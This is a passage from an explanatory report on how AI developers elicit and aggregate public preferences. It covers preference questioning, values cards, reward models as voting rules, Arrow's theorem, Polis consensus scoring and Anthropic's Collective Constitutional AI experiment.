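Six wins out of ten is a modest result, and most groups had only about 30 members. Participants also judged the new cases minutes after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions would still hold a month later. But the test is fair because it compares the model's predictions with each person's own decisions rather than with a researcher's idea of what that person should want.

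### Could five questions replace a log?

A company that stores a user's chats for years can search them for clues to what the user likes. If asking the user a few questions worked as well, the company would have much less reason to keep the chats.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system for users with no history. It relies on correlations between preferences. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The system first learns these correlations from complete preference profiles. It then asks each new user the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one whose answer is expected to most reduce its uncertainty about that user's preferences.

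Suppose half of all users want reassurance and half want a referral to a doctor. The uncertainty about which group Ingrid belongs to is then one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Asking whether she likes short answers would not reduce it if both groups say yes equally often. But suppose 90% of the people who want referrals would rather have a false alarm than miss a warning, compared with 10% of those who want reassurance. Asking Ingrid about false alarms would then identify her group with 90% probability, whichever answer she gives. The uncertainty would fall to 0.47 bits, so the question would provide 0.53 bits of information.

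The system could ask five questions about 15 possible preferences, and a typical user cared about two to four of those preferences. Its answers then got 80.8% of the way to fully matching users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a language model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. The system needed about 12,000 parameters, and the language model had eight billion.

However, a computer program simulated the users, and real people are less consistent. The system also needed other people's profiles before it could work without Ingrid's history. For each subject, the researchers trained it on 80 problems with 50 simulated users per problem, or about 4,000 profiles. A patients' organisation could plausibly collect that many from volunteers who knew how their profiles would be used, which would still be much better than recording what everybody does.

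Neither study compared questions with a real log of someone's behaviour. Questions can probably replace the log for preferences Ingrid can easily state, such as how much detail she wants, but they are less likely to reveal a problem she has never put into words. GPT-4 also needed its pretraining to ask sensible questions.

The answers are also useless if the model does not act on them. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) cites two tests, PrefEval and PersonaMem, in which models often failed to follow preferences that users had already expressed.

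### From a chat to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted something more precise than a rule and closer to what people care about than a preference. They define a value as a set of criteria that someone uses when choosing, and that matter to her for more than practical reasons. If Ingrid is picking a restaurant to see an old friend, being able to talk intimately there is one of the criteria she holds dear, while the restaurant being open is only a practical requirement.

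Their method, moral graph elicitation, has five steps:

1. The participant chooses one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the third from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant writes what the chatbot should consider.
2. GPT-4 interviews her. If she answers with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects, when she has lived by it herself, or what someone she admires would pay attention to.
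3. GPT-4 turns her answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. She can edit it. If somebody else has already made an equivalent card, she sees that one and says whether it fits.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's. She reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most participants who judge a pair agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

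Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value makes clear what really mattered about the old one or balances it with something else.

Ingrid might begin by saying "Chatbots shouldn't play doctor". When asked for a story from her own life, she remembers a nurse who told her plainly which symptoms couldn't wait. Her card might then list what a chatbot should look for: signs that someone needs help today, the fear behind the question, and decisions the person can safely make alone. A developer can check a reply against each item on that list, but could use the slogan for little more than making the chatbot refuse.

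The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. Together they produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgements. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and as many thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, including people whose value others had judged less wise. On questions about trust and fairness, the method scored higher than two exercises in which 300 people proposed and voted on statements.

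Values also seemed to carry over from one situation to another. When participants saw a mixture of cards, they picked 38.2% of those written for their own request and 38.3% of those written for a different one.

The researchers hoped that people with relevant experience would have more influence without anyone naming them as experts. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, it rose to the top of a ranking that passes support along chains of arrows, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the value came from only about 13 of 60 conversations with these participants.

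The stories are the study's weakest point. The researchers designed the prompts so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may have influenced the votes. Participants may have agreed with a well-told story rather than with the ranking of values. This could also explain why the graph had so few loops, because people who go along with stories that all point the same way will rarely create one. Reversing the direction of change in each story for half of the participants would test this. The study also left training a model on the graph for later, so participants judged the graph rather than a chatbot.

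### Answers that the question creates

All these methods assume that Ingrid has a preference before anyone asks, but often she may not. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that an operation has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate, though the facts are the same.

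Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets used in AI research. In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor the maximum score for harm in one wording and zero in another. These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of PluriHarms requests with the same meaning, 70.8% of the raters' scores differed by 15 points or less, but 16.7% differed by more than 30.

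Inconsistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by about 13 points on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. They don't know whether a model trained on the remaining ratings would behave better. It might not, because a rater can be consistent without being accurate, for example by rating every request as extremely harmful.

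People's answers to questions unrelated to AI can also be unstable. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults questions from a long-running American survey on politics, religion and family, then asked them again two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time.

A constructed preference may still be worth having. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin argue in *Beyond expert users* (2026) that an AI should help people form preferences instead of assuming they already have them. Ingrid can say straight away that she wants short answers, but she may need to see two sample replies before she knows which tone she prefers. She can't say whether the chatbot should give absolute or relative risks until somebody explains the difference.

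In a small study, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. None could answer every question without help. Participants could state a preference 85% of the time after asking to see examples, and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. But the researchers counted anything a participant wrote as a preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people will write something even when they have no opinion.

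Current models are poor at helping people work out what they want. Saracay and colleagues tested five models as shopping assistants for simulated customers who had to learn their own preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received the customer's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% after five turns of conversation. None of the models exceeded 56% in conversation.

Whoever explains the choice can steer it. If the company tells Ingrid that referrals overload hospitals and then asks whether she wants one, it has already influenced her answer. Li and colleagues checked for steering and found that people who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much as other people did, but their chatbot only asked questions and wasn't selling anything. A company could guard against steering by having an independent body write the explanations. It could also offer "I don't know" as an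 answer and repeat some questions in different words a few weeks later. Ingrid's stable answers would then deserve more weight than the ones that change.

### Preferences adapted to poor options

A stable answer can also mislead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who pointed out that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Suppose Ingrid has waited more than a year to see a neurologist. She may tell an AI company that a soothing chatbot is all she needs, and give the same answer however often the company asks and however it words the question. If the company relied on that answer, it would design the chatbot around what she has come to accept from a bad health service.

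It could instead ask what she would want if she could see a neurologist next week, or what she would want for her sister. This helps if she has stopped considering better options, but it doesn't settle what to do if her values have really changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a preference formed under pressure isn't better informed than the earlier one, but it is hard to say which changes are legitimate. An interviewer who treats every modest wish as a symptom of hardship would insult people who have thought about their lives and are content.

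Adaptation is an even bigger problem for behaviour logs, because they record only choices among options that existed. An interviewer can also ask about options that don't exist yet.

### Words and conduct

Economists have often trusted choices more than words, because people can say things without having to act on them. Park and colleagues provide some support for this view. Before taking a survey, each of their participants spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours, about topics from childhood to encounters with the police. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and had it predict the person's survey answers. It was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% when it was given only facts such as age, race and party. With a second set of survey answers added to the transcript, its accuracy rose to 72.8%.

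But this extra information didn't help the model predict how people would behave in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Its average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 without them. What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake. But the result may also be partly due to the model, which tended to make its simulated players more rational than real people, whatever information it was given about them.

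Inferring values from conduct has problems of its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual formula, in which the probability that someone chooses option c depends on its expected value to her, E[U(c)], and on how reliably she picks what she values, β:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Suppose Ingrid picks a soothing reply over a referral three times out of four. The formula fits her choices if soothing replies are worth 1.1 points more to her and β is 1. It fits equally well if they are worth 0.55 points more and β is 2. If β could be negative, it would also fit if she valued referrals more and systematically chose against her own interests. The data can't rule out this last explanation, so whoever fits the formula has to assume that she mostly chooses what she values. That assumption is doubtful for a frightened person at two in the morning.

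A system can also keep declared interests separate from inferred ones. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that accepts an interest when a user declares it, even if nothing in her history supports it. When the system infers an interest, it must find enough supporting activity, and the user can then review the description. Ingrid could replace "enjoys reassurance" with "wants to know when to worry".

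The evidence a developer should use depends on the decision. To guess which article Ingrid will open next, the developer should look at what she has opened before. To decide whether a chatbot should soothe her, the developer should give more weight to what she says when she has time to think, because she may regret what she does in a panic.

### Asking about the role instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, rather than treat people's preferences as its target. The people the system affects should negotiate these norms. In the paper's view, preferences come from people's reasons and values, change with the situation, and can be unacceptable. A general assistant, for example, should admit that it may have misjudged what someone wants, leave hard choices to that person, and refuse to help them harm others.

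On their view, what developers already do is closer to this than the usual language suggests. Workers who rank answers judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and so how well the assistant does its job, rather than which answer they would enjoy.

People can give opposite answers when asked what they would like from a model and what a model should do. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted stories. If a company asked the same people whether a model should do this, many might side with the writers. Ingrid might like a chatbot that always calms her down but think a medical chatbot shouldn't do that.

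Asking about roles therefore seems better for deciding how a chatbot should treat everyone, but it doesn't make the answers more reliable or remove disagreement. The raters in PluriHarms judged harm rather than their own enjoyment, and rewording still changed some of their scores a lot. Some people think a good medical assistant gives a frightened patient all the figures, while others think it waits until she asks. A norm that most people accept could also override Ingrid's reasonable wish to be treated differently. The chatbot can still follow her preferences within the limits of the role, for example about how much detail to give, but it should warn her of a dangerous drug interaction whatever she prefers.

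### The answers are personal data too

These methods replace data that people never agreed to give with data that is often more revealing. Klingefjord and colleagues used a language model to search their interviews for participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and found 60. Park and colleagues' interviews ran to about 6,500 words per person. Many such answers are sensitive data under the GDPR, so a company would usually need explicit consent to use them.

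The company can ask for that consent at the start of the interview, but Ingrid might not realise how much it can infer from her answers. Li and colleagues warn that a little information about someone can be enough to predict much else about her. Bose and colleagues designed their system to predict preferences it never asked about. A consent form that covers only what Ingrid types would leave out these inferences.

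Openness about the results can conflict with privacy. Klingefjord and colleagues count it as an advantage that anyone can trace a winning value back to the participants who supplied it. This lets outsiders check that nobody invented the public's views, but it also preserves a link between participants and their opinions on subjects such as abortion. A company using this method could delete each interview once the participant has approved her values card, and let an independent auditor check a sample before deletion. It should also promise participants that it won't use their answers to guess anything else about them or to decide what to sell them.

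## How are many people's answers combined?

Suppose the company asks 100 people how its chatbot should reply to someone worried about a new drug, and they disagree. The chatbot still has to give a reply, so whatever the company does with the answers works as a voting rule, even if nobody there sees it that way. Bachmann and colleagues observe that developers usually combine conflicting preferences implicitly or not at all. Social choice theory can show which voting rule a training method contains and who wins under it.

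### The vote inside a reward score

Developers who train on pairwise choices often begin by fitting a reward model, which gives every reply a single score. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If reply a has the score r(a) and reply b has the score r(b), the probability that a person prefers a is:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

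A reply that scores one point higher than another should be chosen over it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula treats disagreement as noise. If 27% of people choose the lower-scoring reply, it models everyone as having the same preference and sometimes choosing by mistake. But those 27% may be people with epilepsy who want something different. Epilepsy would then be what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model. They proved that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank the replies by Borda count, an old voting rule. With three options, Borda count gives an option two points for each person who ranks it first and one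 point for each person who ranks it second.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward model ranks replies by Borda points, assuming unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each reply any score. At the best fit, a reply's predicted win rate against all its rivals must equal its actual win rate, because otherwise a small change to its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a reply that wins a larger share of its comparisons has a higher score. Ranking by that share is the same as ranking by Borda points.

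Suppose the 100 people compare three replies. Reply A soothes the user, B lists the symptoms that need a doctor today, and C refuses to discuss drugs. Sixty people rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Majority votes against each rival | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| A (soothes) | beats B 60–40, beats C 60–40 | 120 |
| B (lists symptoms) | loses to A 40–60, beats C 100–0 | 140 |
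| C (refuses) | loses to both | 40 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But if every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.3 for B and −1.2 for C, so B gets the highest score. The fitted model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

B is a reasonable compromise because it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of forty people. But B wins only because C is on the list, even though everyone ranks C below B. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. A language model usually writes the candidate replies, and it may produce the same refusal in several wordings. If it adds a reworded copy of C that everyone ranks just below the original, B's lead in average win rate grows from 10 percentage points to 20. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble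 others, but someone has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

Pairwise choices also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little time, but some of the others may never learn how they could afford college.

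A developer could reduce this problem by asking each person for more than one comparison. With only one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about how preferences relate to the features of a reply.

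Borda count also rewards lying. If 21 of the 60 people who like A pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to 119 points and A wins with 120. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but a campaign group in a public consultation might.

Many developers collect several judgements on each pair of replies and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to these labels ranks replies by how many rivals they beat, which is the Copeland rule rather than Borda count. In the example, A beats two rivals and B beats one, so A wins. A step that looks like routine data cleaning therefore decides whether the chatbot in the example soothes people or tells them when to see a doctor. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that developers can also choose the rule openly. It presents several loss functions, the formulas that measure how badly a model fits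 its data, each of which leads to a different voting rule.

### Overruling a unanimous choice

A reward model can't store a separate score for every possible reply. It calculates scores from features of the text, so a change that raises one reply's score affects others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features. They tested two axioms, or conditions that a fair rule should meet:

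- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers one reply to another, it must rank higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of replies, it must produce that ranking.

Bradley-Terry can violate both, and so can every similar method that fits scores by minimising a convex loss, the usual kind.

An example based on their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose the model scores replies using only their length and warmth. Sixty people like long replies and care even more about warmth, while forty like short replies and don't care about warmth. They compare a long warm reply, a medium-length one that is just as warm, and a short cold one, along with a near-copy of each. The best fit gives length a positive weight and warmth almost none, because length alone explains these choices about as well as possible. The copy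 of the short reply is very slightly shorter and warmer than the original, so all 100 people prefer it, sixty for its warmth and forty for its brevity. But the model ranks the copy lower because it is shorter.

Ge and colleagues proved that using majority labels secures majority consistency, but that no rule based only on which reply the majority prefers in each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality. They therefore designed a rule that guarantees both. It counts how many rivals each reply beats. It then takes the replies that the model can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and puts the one with the highest count first. It fills the remaining places in the same way.

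These results show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the Pareto failure to more flexible reward models. But commercial reward models learn their own features, and people are seldom unanimous. Developers should probably check their finished reward models against the comparisons on which nearly everyone agreed, which would take little effort.

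### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule of a certain kind can have every property people might want. His theorem applies to rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking, whatever those individual rankings are. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group ranking does too.
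- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No one person's preferences always become the group's.

Borda count fails the second condition, because removing C reverses the order of A and B. Taking a majority vote on each pair meets all three conditions but may not produce a ranking. Suppose three people rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every reply loses to one of the others.

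*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to human feedback. The theorem implies that no developer can combine rankings in a way that always meets all of Arrow's conditions. But some rules are still better than others, and the theorem doesn't rule out fair public input. A rule that fails only when the group's preferences form a cycle may work well on most questions.

The theorem applies only when the rule must work for every possible set of rankings, and real opinions are often more orderly. If replies can be ordered from most soothing to most cautious, and each person likes a reply less the further it is from their favourite, majority votes between replies don't form cycles. The median person's favourite then never loses a vote.

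Arrow's rules also use only the order of people's preferences. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that rules without a dictator become possible if people can also report how strongly they feel, on a scale that is comparable from person to person. A company could ask for such ratings, but it would have to assume that Ingrid's "9 out of 10" means the same as everyone else's.

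*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers choosing a single winner instead of a full ranking, so the problem remains. But a developer can let the chatbot choose at random. Under a rule called a maximal lottery, the developer sets the probability of each reply so that no other set of probabilities would beat this one on average. The three people whose votes go in a circle would get each reply a third of the time. In the example with 100 people, the chatbot would always give reply A, because A beats both rivals.

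A strong mathematical argument supports this rule. A developer who sees only comparisons can't know how much people care, so some loss of overall satisfaction is unavoidable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that training towards a maximal lottery keeps the worst possible loss as small as any method can, and that the standard method does worse. Random choice would suit a chatbot that writes bedtime stories. It is harder to defend if two patients ask the same question about a drug and only one learns which symptoms are dangerous.

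### Agreement across groups

Polis is open-source software for public consultations. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups and gives each statement a group-aware consensus score, which is high only if every group tends to agree with the statement. Anthropic used this score to select principles for a constitution that members of the public helped to write.

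The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the makers of Polis, explains the calculation. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

p = (number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

The added numbers make each group's estimated probability one half before anyone has voted. The score is the product of these probabilities over all the groups.

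Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements, and the software finds one group of 800 and another of 200. Statement X is "The chatbot should calm the user before anything else", and 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one agree with it. Statement Y is "The chatbot should say which symptoms need a doctor today", and 75% of each group agrees. Majority rule ranks X first, because it has 82% support overall and Y has 75%. Group-aware consensus multiplies the two groups' agreement rates (the small adjustment hardly matters with this many votes), so it ranks Y first, with a score of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 against 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 for X.

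Choosing Y instead of X loses 70 supporters overall but raises support in the small group from 60 people to 150. That seems worthwhile if X would put the small group at risk. But the score gives a united minority something close to a veto, whatever its reasons. If the 200 people rejected a statement that the chatbot should take women's pain as seriously as men's, its score would fall in the same way. The method also favours statements that nobody minds, such as the principle that an AI should be fun. If Ingrid's group and the majority block each other's proposals, the company has to decide the question itself.

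The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.52 with four. A company that adopts every statement scoring above 0.6 would therefore accept it with two groups and reject it with four, even though the level of support is the same.

Redrawing the groups can also change which statement wins. If the same 1,000 people fell into two groups of 500 with 82% support for X in each, X would score 0.67 and beat Y. The groups depend on votes on all the statements, so adding an unrelated statement could in principle change the groups and reverse the order of X and Y. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the groups, and states on its page *Opinion Group* that there is no one right way to find them.

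Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that this problem occurs in practice. The software can report only two to five groups, and it updates them from their previous state as votes arrive. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, keeping the other settings the same. The number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of the 112 conversations where this was possible. In 33 of the others, the recalculation produced more groups, which would usually lower the scores. Neither the reported number nor the recalculated one is necessarily correct.

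The software also influences which statements people see. For most of the period since 2018, it was designed to prioritize statements that had already won agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with had 121 times the priority of an equally divisive one that everyone disagreed with. Early disagreement can therefore keep a statement from people who would have supported it.

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) also found that multiplying the groups' approval rates favors equal numbers of supporters from each group over equal rates of support. Suppose 60 of 100 people agree with a statement, and the 100 are split into groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group agrees, the product is 0.36. If 30 people from each group agree, which is 43% of the large group and everyone in the small one, the product rises to 0.43. Remesh, another consultation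 platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group instead, so it would score these cases 0.60 and 0.43, reversing their order.

Blair and colleagues object to both platforms' reliance on a single division into groups. One of their alternatives measures how often each pair of people who agree with a statement disagree about the other statements. A statement scores highly if it has many supporters who often disagree about the rest. The method doesn't require software to decide how many groups exist, and in their experiments its rankings were much more robust to missing votes. But the result still depends on which other statements people voted on, so whoever writes or removes statements keeps some influence.

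### A small set of statements

A company could choose several statements instead of a single winner, so that together they represent people's views in proportion to how many hold them, much as a parliament gives seats to several parties. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses a language model to do this, and reduced the written opinions of 100 people to five statements.

With five statements for 100 people, each statement should represent about 20 of them. The language model uses what everyone wrote to predict how much any participant would agree with a new statement, and to write statements that a given set of people should like. The model first writes a statement that at least 20 people would strongly support. The procedure adds this statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people it suits best, and repeats with the other 80. Because the model writes new statements, the final list can include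 common ground that no participant had put into words.

The method builds on a condition called justified representation. If n people choose k statements, the condition covers every group of at least n/k people who all agree with some possible statement. At least one member of each such group must agree with a statement on the final list. This prevents a majority from filling the whole list while a large, united minority gets nothing.

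A list can satisfy the condition for a group by including an option that most of the group rejects. In the example with 1,000 people and a list of five, the group of 200 is just large enough to qualify. Because 60 of its members agree with X, a list containing X satisfies the condition for the whole group, and the 140 who reject X are too few to qualify on their own. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that *Generative Social Choice* strengthens the condition. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) proposes another version, which requires options that represent a group's distinctive opinions, so a bland statement that everyone accepts would not be enough.

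Proportional representation can conflict with agreement across groups. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) considers a platform that highlights ten comments with broad support. In the worst case, requiring justified representation cuts the score for broad support to a tenth of what it could have been. The reduction is much smaller if people's preferences fall into clear clusters.

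People may nevertheless prefer a proportional list. Gelauff cites a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, in which participants felt better represented by a summary that used a social choice method than by Polis's summary. But they were judging summaries, and a chatbot has to act. A list might include both "Calm the user before anything else" and "Never calm a user before checking for danger". The company would then know accurately what people think, but not how the chatbot should answer Ingrid.

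The proportions also depend on the accuracy of the language model's predictions. If the model misinterprets how people with epilepsy write about risk, it may count them as supporters of a statement they would reject. The company could easily check this by showing participants the final list and asking which statement, if any, represents their views.

### One default or several

Much of the difficulty comes from having to give everyone the same answer. If users could set how the chatbot talks about drugs, sixty people could choose reply A and forty could choose reply B, and everyone would get their first choice. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to accommodate different preferences. A developer can train separate reward models for groups with different preferences, show users two or three replies side by side, or learn a few common patterns of preference and estimate each user's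 mix of them from a few choices.

Comparing the results of different voting rules can help to decide which questions need a setting. In the example, both Borda count and Copeland put B above C, so there is little reason to offer a chatbot that never discusses drugs as an option. The two rules rank A and B differently, so a setting would be most useful for choosing between those two. A company could run several rules on the same answers and publish the results, so that outsiders could see which decisions depended on its choice of rule.

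Some questions shouldn't be left to each user's settings. A user can choose how much detail she wants without affecting anyone else, but a setting that let the chatbot help with blackmail would harm people who had no say in it. So people still have to agree on common limits, and the company has to combine their answers.

Personalisation can also bring back the data collection that asking people was meant to replace. If Ingrid sets a switch herself, the company has to store only one choice, whereas a system that works out her preferences from her chats needs the chats. That system may also wrongly treat her as a typical person with epilepsy. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may reinforce what users already believe.

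Most users will probably never open the settings. Few of the website owners in Lawenda's survey had switched on Cloudflare's block on AI crawlers, and chatbot users may be no more active. The default would then decide what most people get, so the company still has to choose between A and B, and in this case it shouldn't rely on votes alone. Someone who only wanted comfort may have an anxious evening if the chatbot lists warning signs, but someone who is having a dangerous reaction may not call a doctor in time if it soothes her. That is a good reason to make B the default, even though sixty of the 100 people prefer A.

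## What happened when developers asked the public?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how an AI system should behave, and both published the answers. Anthropic trained an experimental model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted on. OpenAI compared people's preferences with its existing rules and then revised some of the rules. Neither company let the participants decide how a product would behave.

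### A constitution by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. A trial without this filter had attracted too many junk submissions.

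Participants voted on statements in Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which seems to be the number of votes per statement.)

Moderators then cut the statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything a constitution couldn't bring about. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anyone. An AI agent with access to email can, so dropping the statement today would keep the public from voting on a serious question.

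Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. To decide how many to keep, they counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% support in each group. The researchers wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and they expected training to go more smoothly if the new one was about as long and dense as the old. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is about how much agreement a rule needs before it can count as the public's.

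Several less visible choices also affected the final text of 75 rules:

- The researchers merged similar statements, so ten about objectivity and bias became four. Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.
- They reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. A ban on ever controlling or leading humans became a preference for the answer "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans".
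- They gave every rule equal weight, whether it had barely passed or had almost everyone's support.
- They didn't say which rule should win when two conflict, and left this to the model.

Two or three people did the merging independently and then resolved their disagreements. The team published its data and code, so outsiders can redo the selection with a different cut-off, which most developers don't allow.

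### What the public asked for

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public emphasised impartiality more, with rules such as "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". It also wanted the chatbot to be "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities", which Anthropic's rules do not mention. More than half of the public's rules encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's mostly discourage bad behaviour.

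Participants voted down a proposal that AI should be an ordained minister. The two opinion groups disagreed about a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and about another that it should put individual liberty first, so neither was included. The public's constitution therefore has no rule on which should take priority, though a chatbot may still have to answer questions that depend on it.

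Anthropic's constitution had a rule against giving medical advice or sounding like a medical authority. The researchers put a similar statement to the vote, but no such rule is among the 75 in the public's constitution. A model trained on the public's version might therefore be more willing to discuss Ingrid's new drug. But rule 52, "Choose the response that is least scary", could favor a soothing reply over a list of symptoms that need a doctor today. Other rules call for truth and accuracy, and nobody told the model which rules take priority.

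Several rules in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* give a model very little guidance, such as instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". A model can apply these only by relying on standards it learned from its pretraining text and earlier fine-tuning, so the public has less influence over its behavior when the rules are vague.

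### Two models compared

Anthropic's training method, constitutional AI, replaces many of the paid workers' judgements with a model's. The chatbot writes two answers to a request, a model picks the one that better fits a rule in a written constitution, and the developer trains the chatbot on these choices. The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Both models still learned to be helpful from people's comparisons of answers, so the public's rules mainly affected how the model avoided harm.

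On general knowledge and mathematics, the two models performed about equally well. The public's model scored 72.3% on MMLU and 85.6% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other model. Human raters found them equally helpful. In a separate comparison of harmlessness, Anthropic's version had a small lead that was only just statistically significant. A gap of that size means winning about 53% of head-to-head comparisons. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

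The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether the models fell back on stereotypes when a question, such as which of two people did something wrong, came without enough information to answer it. The public's model was less biased on all nine characteristics tested, including race, age and religion, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The rule on disability may explain part of this. The rules against stating things without good evidence may also have helped, since the right response to such a question is that nobody can tell.

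The public's model was also slightly worse at reproducing the public's opinions. On questions from American opinion surveys, it matched the answers of every political group two to three percentage points less closely than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take a side. That isn't necessarily a failure, since people who vote for an impartial chatbot are asking for one that doesn't favor their own views.

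The results show that public rules can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. However, the team had no direct way to measure whether the model follows the rules. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much the differences would vary between training runs.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's first exercise of this kind was more modest. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to rank and propose ways of making AI safe for the public, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond. The Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that people ranked oversight and good governance above any particular risk. The risk that worried them most was relying too much on systems that even researchers don't fully understand. Six participants later discussed their concerns with OpenAI at a roundtable.

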